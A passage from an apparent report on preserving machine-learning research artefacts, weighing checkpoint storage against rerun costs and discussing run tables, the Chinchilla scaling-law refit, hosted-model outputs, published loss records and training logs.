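A weight-only checkpoint takes 2 bytes per parameter. A full training state takes 14 bytes, or 12 if the program leaves out the 16-bit weights and recovers them by rounding the 32-bit master copy. The random-number state and the position in the data add very little. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore has 14 GB of weights and a full state of 84 to 98 GB. Some training programs reduce the full state by storing the optimizer's running averages at lower precision.

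### Pricing one run

Suppose that a team trains this model on 2 trillion tokens. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and about twice as many to work out the gradients. The total is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

An H100 GPU can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes 59,000 GPU-hours, or nearly ten days on 256 GPUs. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed reserved H100s at $5.191 per GPU-hour in most US regions in August 2026, so one run would cost about $306,000. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a going rate of $2.35 an hour in March 2026 for customers who committed to a full year, which would cut the cost by more than half.

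In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* listed rates equivalent to $0.02 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per month for its Standard class and $0.0012 for its Archive class, which is meant for rarely opened files.

| What the team keeps | Size | Ten years in Standard | Ten years in Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 14 GB | $31 | $2 |
| 100 weight-only checkpoints | 1.4 TB | $3,100 | $190 |
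| 100 full training states | 9.8 TB | $21,900 | $1,300 |

Storing all 100 full states for ten years costs about 7% of a rerun in Standard and 0.4% in Archive. If curation takes one person two weeks at $3,000 a week, it adds $6,000. Archiving then breaks even if the chance that the states will be used once is about 9% in Standard or 2.4% in Archive. Curation makes up most of the cost in Archive, so the team would save more there by writing its documentation during the run than by deleting checkpoints.

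These figures cover all 100 states together, but the team could also delete some of them and later recreate a missing one from its predecessor. Recreating one state would repeat a hundredth of the run, at about $3,060, whereas keeping it costs $219 in Standard or $13 in Archive. Storage is again about 7% or 0.4% of the cost of regeneration. Partial replay requires the extra space for full states, because weight-only checkpoints can't serve as starting points in this way.

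Google Cloud also charges $0.05 per gibibyte to read from Archive and $0.12 per gibibyte to send the data over the internet. Downloading the whole set of full states once would therefore cost about $1,550, more than storing it for ten years. Downloading a single state would cost about $16, and many checks need only one or two.

### Smaller and larger runs

The next table repeats the calculation for a model of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens and one of 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Storage costs are for ten years, with Standard listed first and Archive second.

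| | 100 million parameters | 7 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 8.4 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| H100 GPU-hours | 0.8 | 59,000 | 25 million |
| Cost of one rerun | $4.40 | $306,000 | $131 million |
| 100 weight-only checkpoints | $45 / $3 | $3,100 / $190 | $179,000 / $11,000 |
| 100 full training states | $313 / $19 | $21,900 / $1,300 | $1.25 million / $75,000 |
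| Reruns that would cost as much as storing the full states | 72 / 4 | 0.07 / 0.004 | 0.01 / 0.0006 |

For the small model, by contrast, most teams should delete the intermediate states. A small model probably won't reach 40% of the GPU's peak speed, but deleting them would still make sense if the rerun cost five times as much. Teams should still keep the final weights, which cost 45 cents to store for ten years in Standard and which a rerun might not match.

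Storage becomes cheaper relative to a rerun as the number of training tokens grows, because more tokens raise the cost of the run but leave the checkpoints the same size. The number of parameters doesn't affect the comparison, because doubling it doubles both the size of every checkpoint and the cost of the run. At these prices, storing 100 full states in Standard for ten years costs as much as one rerun when the model has trained on about 143 billion tokens. In Archive, the break-even point is about 9 billion tokens.

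Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. Their checkpoints are large relative to the computing used to train them, because the team has to store every parameter. If a model uses one parameter in 20 for each token, the break-even points are 20 times as high, at about 2.9 trillion tokens in Standard and 170 billion in Archive.

Nobody would pay $131 million to rerun the largest model's training, so keeping its checkpoints does not really save that amount, and R has to be read differently. The storage should be judged by whether being able to examine the run later is worth $75,000 to $1.25 million, which is at most 1% of what the run cost. That seems clearly worthwhile for a model that many people use or whose safety is in dispute.

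### Cheaper compute and better algorithms

Old runs become cheaper to repeat, which weakens the case for paying for storage. If performance per dollar keeps rising at Epoch AI's 49% a year, the $306,000 run will cost about $5,700 to repeat in ten years. That is less than the cost of keeping 100 full states in Standard for the decade, though still over four times the cost in Archive. But checks can come much sooner. The first outside check of AlphaChip appeared less than two years after the paper, and the $306,000 run would still cost about $138,000 to repeat after two years.

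Recent rental prices, however, have risen. In a worked example from March 2025, AWS priced eight H100s at $31.46 an hour. By August 2026, the price in the same region was $41.53, an increase of 32%. The price of the newer H200 rose in two steps. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports the first, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour for eight H200s in most regions. The Miami Herald reported further increases of about 20% on some key GPUs from July 2026.

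At other providers, prices rose for some GPUs and fell for others. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks 17 GPU models across 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones, and rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group. The listings behind each median change from month to month.

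Rerunning on newer AWS chips costs more, because their extra speed in 16-bit arithmetic does not make up for their higher hourly price. At August 2026 prices and 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the 7-billion-parameter run costs about $276,000 on A100s (released in 2020), $306,000 on H100s and $320,000 on B200s (announced by Nvidia in 2024). Newer chips gain more speed over older ones with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but switching to those changes the run that the reader wanted to check.

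Someone who can afford to repeat a run may still be unable to get the GPUs. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said AWS's large committed capacity is mostly sold out through 2027. AWS holds some capacity back for customers who pay by the hour, but engineers report trouble getting even ordinary machines that way.

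This shortage may not last, and one or two years of rising prices do not disprove a longer trend. Storage prices can rise too. Google Cloud raised one of its storage rates from $0.010 to $0.015 per gigabyte per month in the round of changes that ended in April 2023. Changes of this size would not alter the example's result, because computing would have to become about 14 times cheaper relative to storage before keeping the full states in Standard storage cost as much as one rerun.

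Better algorithms are a weaker reason to delete files. They let a new model reach an old model's score with less computation, but training with a new algorithm does not repeat the old run. It can show that the score is attainable, but not whether the original recipe produced the original result or what was in the original data. Faster code that does the same mathematics does make a true rerun cheaper, although it usually changes the rounding and so gives slightly different weights.

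### What weather and climate modellers keep

Weather and climate researchers, who keep very large archives, have done the most to turn this trade-off into guidance. Di Girolamo and colleagues note that the archive of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts held 100 pebibytes in 2015, over 10,000 times the size of the 100 full states in the example, and was growing by 45% a year.

Mullendore and colleagues recommend deciding what to save based on a project's purpose. Most projects are for knowledge production, meaning they run simulations to answer a scientific question. These should save little or no raw output and instead share the whole workflow and a few smaller derived results. Data production projects, such as the large comparisons of climate models, create output for other people and should preserve everything those users need. Bitwise reproducibility is rarely the goal,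 because a finding about storms should hold despite small differences between simulated storms.

The same team then developed a scoring system through three workshops. *What about Model Data?* (Schuster, Mayernik and colleagues, 2023) sets out its 17 questions under eight themes. A total below 48 means preserving few outputs, 48 to 72 selected outputs, and above 72 most outputs. The last two columns below show how someone might score two of the training runs above, treating each as an ordinary research project.

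| Theme | Possible points | What earns a high score | 7 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community commitment | 3–18 | Many people will reuse the output | 3 | 3 |
| Access through the repository | 2–12 | Users can easily download or analyse the files | 5 | 2 |
| Access to the simulation workflow | 4–12 | Others would struggle to rerun the model | 9 | 9 |
| Access to the processing workflow | 3–9 | Others would struggle to rerun the analysis | 3 | 3 |
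| Usability of the output | 1–6 | The files follow common standards | 6 | 6 |
| Replicability of features | 1–9 | A rerun would not show the same features | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of running | 2–12 | The run takes a lot of computing and labour | 10 | 12 |
| Cost of the repository | 1–12 | Storing everything is cheap | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 17–90 | | 50 | 42 |

On these scores, less output should be kept from the larger run than from the smaller one, which is the reverse of the decision rule's result. The scoring system gives equal weight to the costs of running and storage, but it scores each on its own scale and adds the results. Points for running cost stop rising once a run counts as expensive, so a $300,000 run and a $131 million run score the same on cost, while a larger volume of files keeps lowering the total. The decision rule compares the two costs directly. The scoring system is more useful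 for things without a price, such as how widely others will reuse the files. If the 7-billion-parameter run were part of a set that other researchers use as a reference, it would score at least 13 for community commitment. Schuster and colleagues treat that alone as enough reason to plan on keeping most of the output.

Their advice on which files to leave out also transfers poorly to machine learning. They interviewed modellers about 12 projects and found that archives generally exclude restart files and log files as no longer relevant once a model has finished running. That makes sense when the subject of study is the atmosphere, which others can study with a different model. In machine learning, the trained model is often the subject itself, so its restart files and logs are part of the evidence, as the UCSD group's logs were in the AlphaChip dispute.

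Modellers shrink an archive by compressing files, saving output at a coarser resolution than the simulation used, keeping only the variables that matter to the study, or keeping just the data behind the figures. A machine-learning team can similarly save fewer checkpoints, or store some as weights alone.

Schuster and colleagues recommend doing the scoring and contacting a repository before a project starts, and including the cost of preservation in the funding proposal. Preserving the 7-billion-parameter run, with 100 full states and two weeks of curation, would add between $7,300 and $27,900 to a computing budget of $306,000.

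## Keeping calculated values

The full archive of the 7-billion-parameter run in the last section takes up 9.8 TB, but the numbers in a paper usually fit in a few kilobytes. A team studying how loss depends on model size might train 400 models and record 20 values for each, including its settings and final loss. That table takes about 80 KB, less than a hundred-thousandth of the space needed for the weights of a single 7-billion-parameter model. With it, a reader can test the study's main claim in minutes on a laptop, and few other artefacts allow as much checking for their size. The best-known table of this kind was never released, so other researchers had to reconstruct it from a picture.

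### The Chinchilla refit

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then summarised the final losses in a formula, known as a scaling law:

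L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. A fitting program chooses the five constants E, A, B, α and β so that the formula matches the measured losses as closely as possible.

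Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a model twice as large can see only half as many tokens. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either one would help equally:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways. Two of them compared groups of runs more directly and pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter. The team used that ratio to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The third method, fitting the formula, gave a different answer.

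In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the third estimate without a table of runs. The original paper had a scatter plot that showed each model's size and training compute by position and its loss by colour. They converted the plot to a format that stores every point's coordinates and colour as text, then matched each colour to the scale beside the plot. The scale had only 256 shades, so they could read each loss only to within about 0.01. They also had to assume where the model sizes fell on an axis without tick marks. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five with unexpectedly high losses, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

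| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | About 70 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2,085.4 | 0.3658 | About 20 |

Substituting Chinchilla's size and data into the balance condition gives different results for the two fits. With the refitted constants, both sides come to 0.028, so the model was well balanced. With the published constants, the model side is 0.029 and the data side is 0.041, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. A company that followed the published formula would have bought or collected far more data for each parameter than DeepMind's other two methods recommended.

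A lead author on the 2022 paper later confirmed the cause. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps barely reduce the error. The DeepMind team had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up. This made each measured improvement so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit.

The same mistake affected the error bars, which the team calculated by refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data. Each time, the constants hardly moved from their starting values, so the results were almost identical. The paper therefore reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

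They found a second problem themselves, from comments left in the paper's source files. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, this makes the data term about 13% too large and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, four times the precision with which they could read the colours. The rounding caused most of the mismatch between the published formula and the data, but they attribute the ratio of 70 to the early stop.

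A released table of each run's model size, token count and loss would have taken up perhaps 20 KB. It would have given Besiroglu and colleagues all of the runs at full precision, and nobody could have suspected that the disagreement came from misreading colours. A column of notes might have explained the high losses of the five outlying runs, which are still unexplained. Anyone who fitted the formula to the table in 2022 would have seen that the constants were off, two years before the refit appeared. The table alone would not have shown why the original fit went wrong, because that fault was in the analysis code.

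The refit is also compatible with a wide range of ratios, from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, for budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more. The original team could have narrowed this range by releasing the missing runs, but probably not by much, since 240 runs are already more than half of the total.

### What happened to the reconstructed table

After Besiroglu and colleagues published their reconstruction, other researchers used it to study further questions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that applying the standard formula to the model dimensions printed in the 2022 paper gave different parameter counts from those printed beside them. The counts differed for all 50 models listed, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A modified formula matched the printed counts for 44 of the 50.

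Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the scaling law with each set of counts, using Besiroglu and colleagues' code, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 every time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count made the best ratio rise or fall with the budget. That can happen if one team counts the embedding weights, which convert tokens into numbers, and another leaves them out. The ambiguity did not undermine the Chinchilla result, but a table of runs still needs a note on how its authors counted.

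Copies of the reconstruction have also begun to differ. One widely used collection of training losses rounds model sizes to the nearest 10 million and recalculates the token counts from the compute, so its highest ratio of tokens to parameters is 379, compared with 341 in the unrounded version. Researchers have no original table in which to check the true figure.

### How often researchers release their losses

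Few scaling studies publish the values behind their curves. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which expressed their findings as a formula.

| What the paper provided | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
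| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured scores or checkpoints | 17 |

Scores and checkpoints share a row, so the number of papers that released a table of scores may be lower than 17. These tables would have been small. Many papers did not state how many data points they fitted, but most of those that did used fewer than 50. Cost can hardly explain why two-thirds of the papers provided neither scores nor checkpoints. Some companies may have wanted to keep their results from competitors, and other authors probably never thought of publishing the table.

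When researchers release losses, others can combine them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) combines ten public releases from nine studies. Five releases contain the final losses of 984 fully trained models. The other five contain losses recorded partway through training, which brings the total to 12,531 data points. The Chinchilla reconstruction, which takes its losses from the colours of one plot, supplies 245 of the 984 final losses, or about a quarter of the main dataset.

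Kricheli and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a study trains every model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If D is always k times N and the exponents α and β are equal, the scaling law becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

The data then determine the sum in the brackets but not A and B separately. Many pairs of values fit equally well but make different predictions at other ratios. In practice the exponents are close but not identical, so the fit can separate A from B, but only very imprecisely. More decimal places in the table would not help much, because the missing information would have to come from additional runs.

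To test this on other people's data, they fitted formulas to pairs of subsets with the same number of points, one covering a narrow range of ratios and the other a wider range. They compared how well each formula predicted held-out points at extreme ratios. In the five releases with finished runs, the narrow subset's relative error rose by 40% (95% interval 24% to 52%) for every tenfold increase in the wider subset's advantage in coverage. With all ten releases, the estimate was 4% (−10% to 21%), so the effect was no longer detectable.

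The evidence from these public releases is weaker than the 40% suggests. Subsets with wider coverage won only 47% of the direct comparisons on finished runs. Kricheli and colleagues also amended their protocol six times, four of them after seeing earlier results. They documented each change and published a table of 14,065 rows along with the code, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis under the original rules with very little computation. Nobody could have discovered from the combined estimate alone that one release with extremely low ratios accounts for much of the disagreement, or that leaving it out raises the estimate for the other nine to 28%.

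Their own archive follows the logic of the decision rule in the last section. They left out the results of the repeated fits, which used 512 random seeds, because anyone can regenerate them from the run table with the released code. The repository of Farseer, the largest release of finished runs, has no stated licence, so the combined table includes only Farseer's model sizes, token counts and three columns of losses.

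### What to save

A study of expensive models should keep four kinds of calculated values. The sizes in the table below are rough estimates. The first row covers 400 training runs, and the second and third rows each cover one model answering 10,000 test questions.

| What to save | Contents | Approximate size | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run table | One row per training run, with settings and final loss | 80 KB | Refit curves and try other formulas |
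| Per-example predictions | Question identifier, prediction, correct answer and score | 0.5 MB | Recalculate scores and compare models question by question |
| Raw evaluation outputs | The full text of each answer, the prompt and the sampling settings | 40 MB | Score the answers again by another method |
| Figure data | The exact values plotted in each figure | A few KB per figure | Check or redraw the figure without reading colours |

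The run table should include failed and abandoned runs, with a short reason for each. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the authors dropped runs that did not fit. The problems with the Chinchilla data suggest several other columns that authors might omit.

| Column | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Parameters, with and without embedding weights | The two counts can lead to different trends |
| Training tokens and compute, recorded separately | Deriving one from the other introduces errors |
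| Final loss, unrounded, and how it was averaged | Small errors in loss can change a fitted exponent |
| Evaluation text and tokeniser | Losses on different texts or tokens are not comparable |
| Learning-rate schedule and whether the run finished | A loss taken partway through may differ from that of a shorter, completed run |
| Random seed | Repeats with new seeds show how much luck matters |
| Code version and checkpoint hash | Readers can connect the row to other artefacts |

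For most purposes one final loss per run is enough here, and the full loss curve belongs with the training log.

Per-example predictions are valuable because a single score doesn't show where two models agree. Suppose model A answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 820. If they differ on only 40 questions, with B right on 30 of those and A on 10, the gap is about 3.2 standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. If they differ on 300, with B right on 160 and A on 140, the gap is about 1.2 standard errors, and B's lead could easily be chance. The published scores would be 80% and 82% in both cases. Eaves and colleagues, whose audit of binding-affinity models appeared earlier, rank such predictions among the most useful and easiest files to share.

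Keeping a model's raw outputs makes it possible to correct mistakes in scoring. A script that looks for a letter from A to D may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote out the whole sentence. With the saved text, a reader can correct the script and rescore everything in seconds, whereas with only the scores, nobody can detect or repair the mistake without running the model again. Saved outputs can also be rescored if someone later finds wrong answers in the benchmark. If another model did the grading, the archive should also include its verdicts and instructions. At the Google Cloud price used earlier, keeping 40 MB in Standard storage for ten years costs about 9 cents.

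Schnell (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for a Computational Biologist's Laboratory Notebook*, recommends storing the raw data for every figure so that researchers have the exact values and can redraw the figure later. Schnell also advises recording intermediate results, because they can reveal discrepancies with the final ones. If a figure shows averages, the archive should also include the individual values, since a reader cannot recover the spread from the averages.

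### Outputs from hosted models

Many studies test models that run only on a company's servers. The researchers have no weights to archive, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a code-writing model used in many papers. After complaints, the company kept it available to researchers for a while. Once a model is withdrawn, the saved outputs are the only remaining evidence of what it did.

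The team should keep everything the service returned, along with the exact model identifier, the date, the complete prompt including any system instructions, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A general product name is not enough, because a company may replace the model behind it without changing the name. If the service provides the probabilities of the tokens it chose, the team should save these too, because they show how close the model came to a different answer.

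Asking each question several times while the model is still available also makes the archive more useful, because a single answer might be unusual and later readers could not tell. Storing ten answers to each of the 10,000 questions increases the archive from 40 MB to 400 MB, which is still small enough to attach to a paper.

### Expensive values kept for reuse

Some calculated values take so much computing to produce that a team releases them mainly for others to build on. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) is a table of such values for neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network designs. Testing one search method normally requires training hundreds or thousands of networks. Ying and colleagues instead trained all of the roughly 423,000 designs in a restricted family on a small image-recognition task, three times each at four training lengths. This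 produced over five million trained networks and took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips.

NAS-Bench-101 published the accuracies, training times and parameter counts of about five million trained networks in a file of about 2 GB. A researcher can test a search method by looking up these results instead of training the networks. The weights would have taken up about 20 TB as 32-bit numbers, even if the networks averaged only a million parameters each. But the table contains only the measurements its makers chose to record, so someone who wants to know how these networks handle blurred images has to train them again.

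Other precomputed values serve as training data. Programs that predict a protein's shape often start from an alignment, a list of related proteins with their matching parts lined up. Finding those relatives means searching enormous databases. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights but not the alignments it was trained on, so outsiders who wanted to retrain it had to repeat the searches. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 16 million alignments. If each search took ten processor-minutes, repeating them all would take about 2.7 million processor-hours. The sequence databases also grow over time, so a new search may return different relatives, and the saved alignment is the only exact record of the data a model was trained on.

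Quantum chemistry has a similar trade-off on a larger scale. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 100 million calculations of the energy of a molecular system and the forces on its atoms. The calculations took about six billion processor-core hours, or nearly 700,000 years on one core. At 8 bytes each, 100 million energies fit in 0.8 GB, though the forces and atomic positions need considerably more. Researchers use the results to train models that estimate the same quantities much faster.

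The expected number of uses, n in the decision rule, is high for all three datasets, so releasing them makes sense even though curation takes a lot of work. With so many uses, one undetected error can affect hundreds of later studies. A team releasing such a dataset should therefore keep the input files and software versions for every calculation, so that users can repeat a random sample. This is feasible here because each calculation takes fairly little computing time, and the total is large only because there are millions of them.

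### OpenAI's loss record

A few numbers can support a useful analysis even when the weights are secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, records how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the main stage of training before a company turns a model into an assistant. The measure is perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures help competitors but hopes that developers will use the measure for shared safety standards.

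Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. The analysis fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and it needed no GPU or access to the models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

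Other readers immediately proposed explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the recent drop is partly OpenAI catching up, and the slope after February exaggerates its lasting rate of progress. The values are compatible with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the second line is based on less than a year of models and the record does not separate the effects of compute, data and better methods.

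Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokeniser cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11% even when the model predicts the whole text equally well. Without a correction, this would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look sharper. The post also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which its author doubts, and that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small.

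OpenAI could address both points without releasing any weights or code. It could publish each model's total loss and the number of characters in the text, which would remove the dependence on tokens. It could also publish each model's loss on each held-out document, identified only by a number, so that readers could calculate error bars and check whether a few documents account for the trend. For 13 models and 1,000 documents, this would be a table of 13,000 entries.

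Outsiders can check more when the weights are public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used perplexities of open-weight models on code, web text and other material to test an objection to limiting AI development by perplexity. The objection is that models with the same perplexity may still become more capable through later training. Ivanov estimates that capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, whichever kind of text was used. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements on a second text.

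After another company published its values, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by sharing Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves, but they can compare the levels only if both companies use the same text and correct for their tokenisers. A shared public test text would therefore be more useful than further points measured on either company's private text.

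### What values cannot prove

All of these analyses take the values as given. If OpenAI had miscalculated one model's loss, METR's lines would be wrong, and the record might not reveal the error. Likewise, the refit would have reproduced any mistake the Chinchilla team had made in measuring losses.

A reader can look for inconsistencies. Besiroglu and colleagues became suspicious because the error bars were impossibly narrow and the third method disagreed with the other two. Invented numbers may also be too smooth or arithmetically impossible, such as an accuracy that no whole number of correct answers could produce. These tests catch careless errors and careless fraud, but plausible simulated values with realistic noise can pass them all.

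For a run table, repeating a few of the cheap runs gives stronger evidence. Training a model with 70 million parameters on 5 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or an hour and a half on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. That costs about $8 at the August 2026 price used earlier, and perhaps several times more in practice because small models use the hardware less efficiently. The reader should choose the runs at random, so that the authors cannot prepare for the check. A match makes the rest of the table more credible, though it is weaker evidence about the largest runs, which matter most and few readers can afford to repeat. Repeating a run also requires the training data, and Chinchilla's are private.

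Computer-checked proofs in mathematics avoid this problem. Such a proof is a file in which each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program, such as the core of the widely used proof checker Lean, can verify every step. Finding the proof may have taken years of human work or an enormous amount of computing, but readers do not have to repeat that work or trust whoever did it. They only need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and to trust the checker and the stated assumptions.

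A row in a run table contains no evidence that its values are correct. A model's reported loss of 2.31 is the result of a run on particular machines, and it cannot be deduced from the settings in the other columns. A reader who doubts it has to check it against the weights and the training records.

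## Keeping training logs and run records

The run record shows what the machines did and what people changed during a run, while a run table shows how each run ended. Most of the record is plain text and numbers, so it takes up little space. For the 7-billion-parameter example, logging 20 values at every update would produce about 80 MB, assuming 4 million tokens per update. Keeping that in Standard storage for ten years would cost about 18 cents. Since a rerun can't recreate the original record, the team has to save it during the run.

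### What a run record should contain

Long runs rarely go as planned. A talk on large-scale training by sam.onl (2026) reports 419 failures in 54 days during the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours. Automated recovery handled 99% of them. A configuration file written before the run does not record these events, so a useful record needs several other entries.

| Entry | Question it answers |
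|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Which settings did the run really use? |
| Code commit (the identifier of one saved version of the code) | Which program produced this model? |
| Software and hardware versions | Could a different library or chip explain a different result? |
| Random seeds | Which random choices separate this run from its repeats? |
| Data manifest (a list of files with their hashes) and data order | What did the model train on, and when? |
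| Loss and gradient curves | Was training stable, and had the loss stopped falling? |
| Restarts | Where did the run stop, and did it skip or repeat any data when it resumed? |
| Manual interventions | What did people change, at which step, and why? |
| Failed and abandoned runs | How many attempts did the result take? |
| Total compute | What did the result cost, including discarded work? |

The archived configuration should come from the running program, because plans change. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes LightningLM, a family of language models with up to 120 billion parameters, each trained on a single eight-GPU machine. Some planning files for the 9-billion-parameter model give a batch size of 128, but that setting ran out of memory. The logs record 458,752 tokens per update, or 56 sequences of 8,192 tokens. A single software list for all the models would also mislead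 readers, because the largest model used newer software than the others and needed a patch to prevent crashes.

Some entries in a run record are useful only together. The documentation of *rig training logs*, a public dataset of logs from small language models, warns that a seed does not identify a run on its own and that hardware is part of a result. Tübingen ML Cloud's *Reproducibility*, a university guide from July 2026, adds the job number, the container image (a packaged copy of the software) and whether the program ran in deterministic mode. Each checkpoint of *Pramana* (2026), a fine-tuned reasoning model, has the code commit in its metadata to keep code and weights connected.

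People or AI agents have to write a few sentences to record interventions and failed attempts. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a system in which AI agents train language models, has a template that would also suit human teams. After each iteration, the agent adds an entry with a status (completed, failed or blocked), the motivation, the method, the main settings, the exact result and the file locations. Little research exists on how well developers keep such records, so *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes to search public code for common logging faults.

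### Adding measurements after the run

Teams can't log everything during training. In one test on a small image model, recording the distribution of weights, gradients and activations four times per epoch (one pass through the data) added 180% to the training time. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, describe a way to postpone such measurements until somebody needs them:

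1. During training, the program logs basic values such as the loss and saves checkpoints periodically, for example once per epoch.
2. Later, a researcher has a question that the log can't answer and adds a logging statement to the training code.
3. If the question concerns the model at the end of each epoch, the program loads the saved checkpoints and skips the training between them. If it concerns something within an epoch, such as the gradient for each batch, the program repeats that stretch of training from the previous checkpoint.
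4. The program compares the new log with the original and warns the researcher if anything differs apart from the added entries.

Their software, flor, decides how often to save. Suppose that saving a checkpoint takes time M, training for one epoch takes time C, and the program has completed n epochs and saved k checkpoints. At the settings they used, it saves another if

M / C < ε × n / (k + 1)

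where ε is the largest acceptable overhead, set at 6.67% in their tests. This keeps the total time spent saving below 6.67% of the training time. If saving takes a quarter as long as an epoch, the program saves about once every four epochs.

Garcia and colleagues tested flor on eight training jobs, and none exceeded the overhead limit. With the rule switched off, overhead reached 91% and 28% on two fine-tuning jobs, which had large checkpoints and short epochs. Saving in the background lowered average checkpointing overhead from 4.76% to 1.74%.

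Replay was 7 to 1,123 times faster than retraining when the new measurement was taken between epochs, and the longest jobs gained most. Measurements within epochs required repeating all the training, but several machines could share the work by starting from different checkpoints. For a job of 200 epochs on 16 GPUs, some GPUs have to process 13 epochs, so the best possible speed-up is about 15.4 times, and the measured speed-up was close to that.

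Large language models often see most of their data only once, so the interval between two checkpoints takes the place of an epoch. If 100 full training states are saved, taking new gradient measurements for one interval would require about a hundredth of the compute of a rerun. Measuring the whole run would take as much compute as a full rerun, even if many machines shared the work. Small values, such as the overall size of the gradient, are therefore worth logging at every update, while bulky ones can be left for replay.

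| What a reader wants to know | Can checkpoints replace the log? |
|---|---|
| The model's score on a new test at a saved step | Yes, weights are enough |
| Detailed gradients around a jump in the loss | Yes, with a full training state, the code and the data, if the jump happens again |
| The loss at every update | Only by repeating the whole run |
| Which examples were in a batch | Only with the data manifest and order |
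| Why somebody lowered the learning rate | No |
| When machines failed and how much time that cost | No |
| What happened in an abandoned run | Only if its own checkpoints survive |

A researcher who can replay a run still needs the original log, because in step 4 they compare the replay's loss values with the logged ones. Without the logged values, nobody can tell whether the replay followed the original run.

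### Public logbooks, from OPT-175B to Marin

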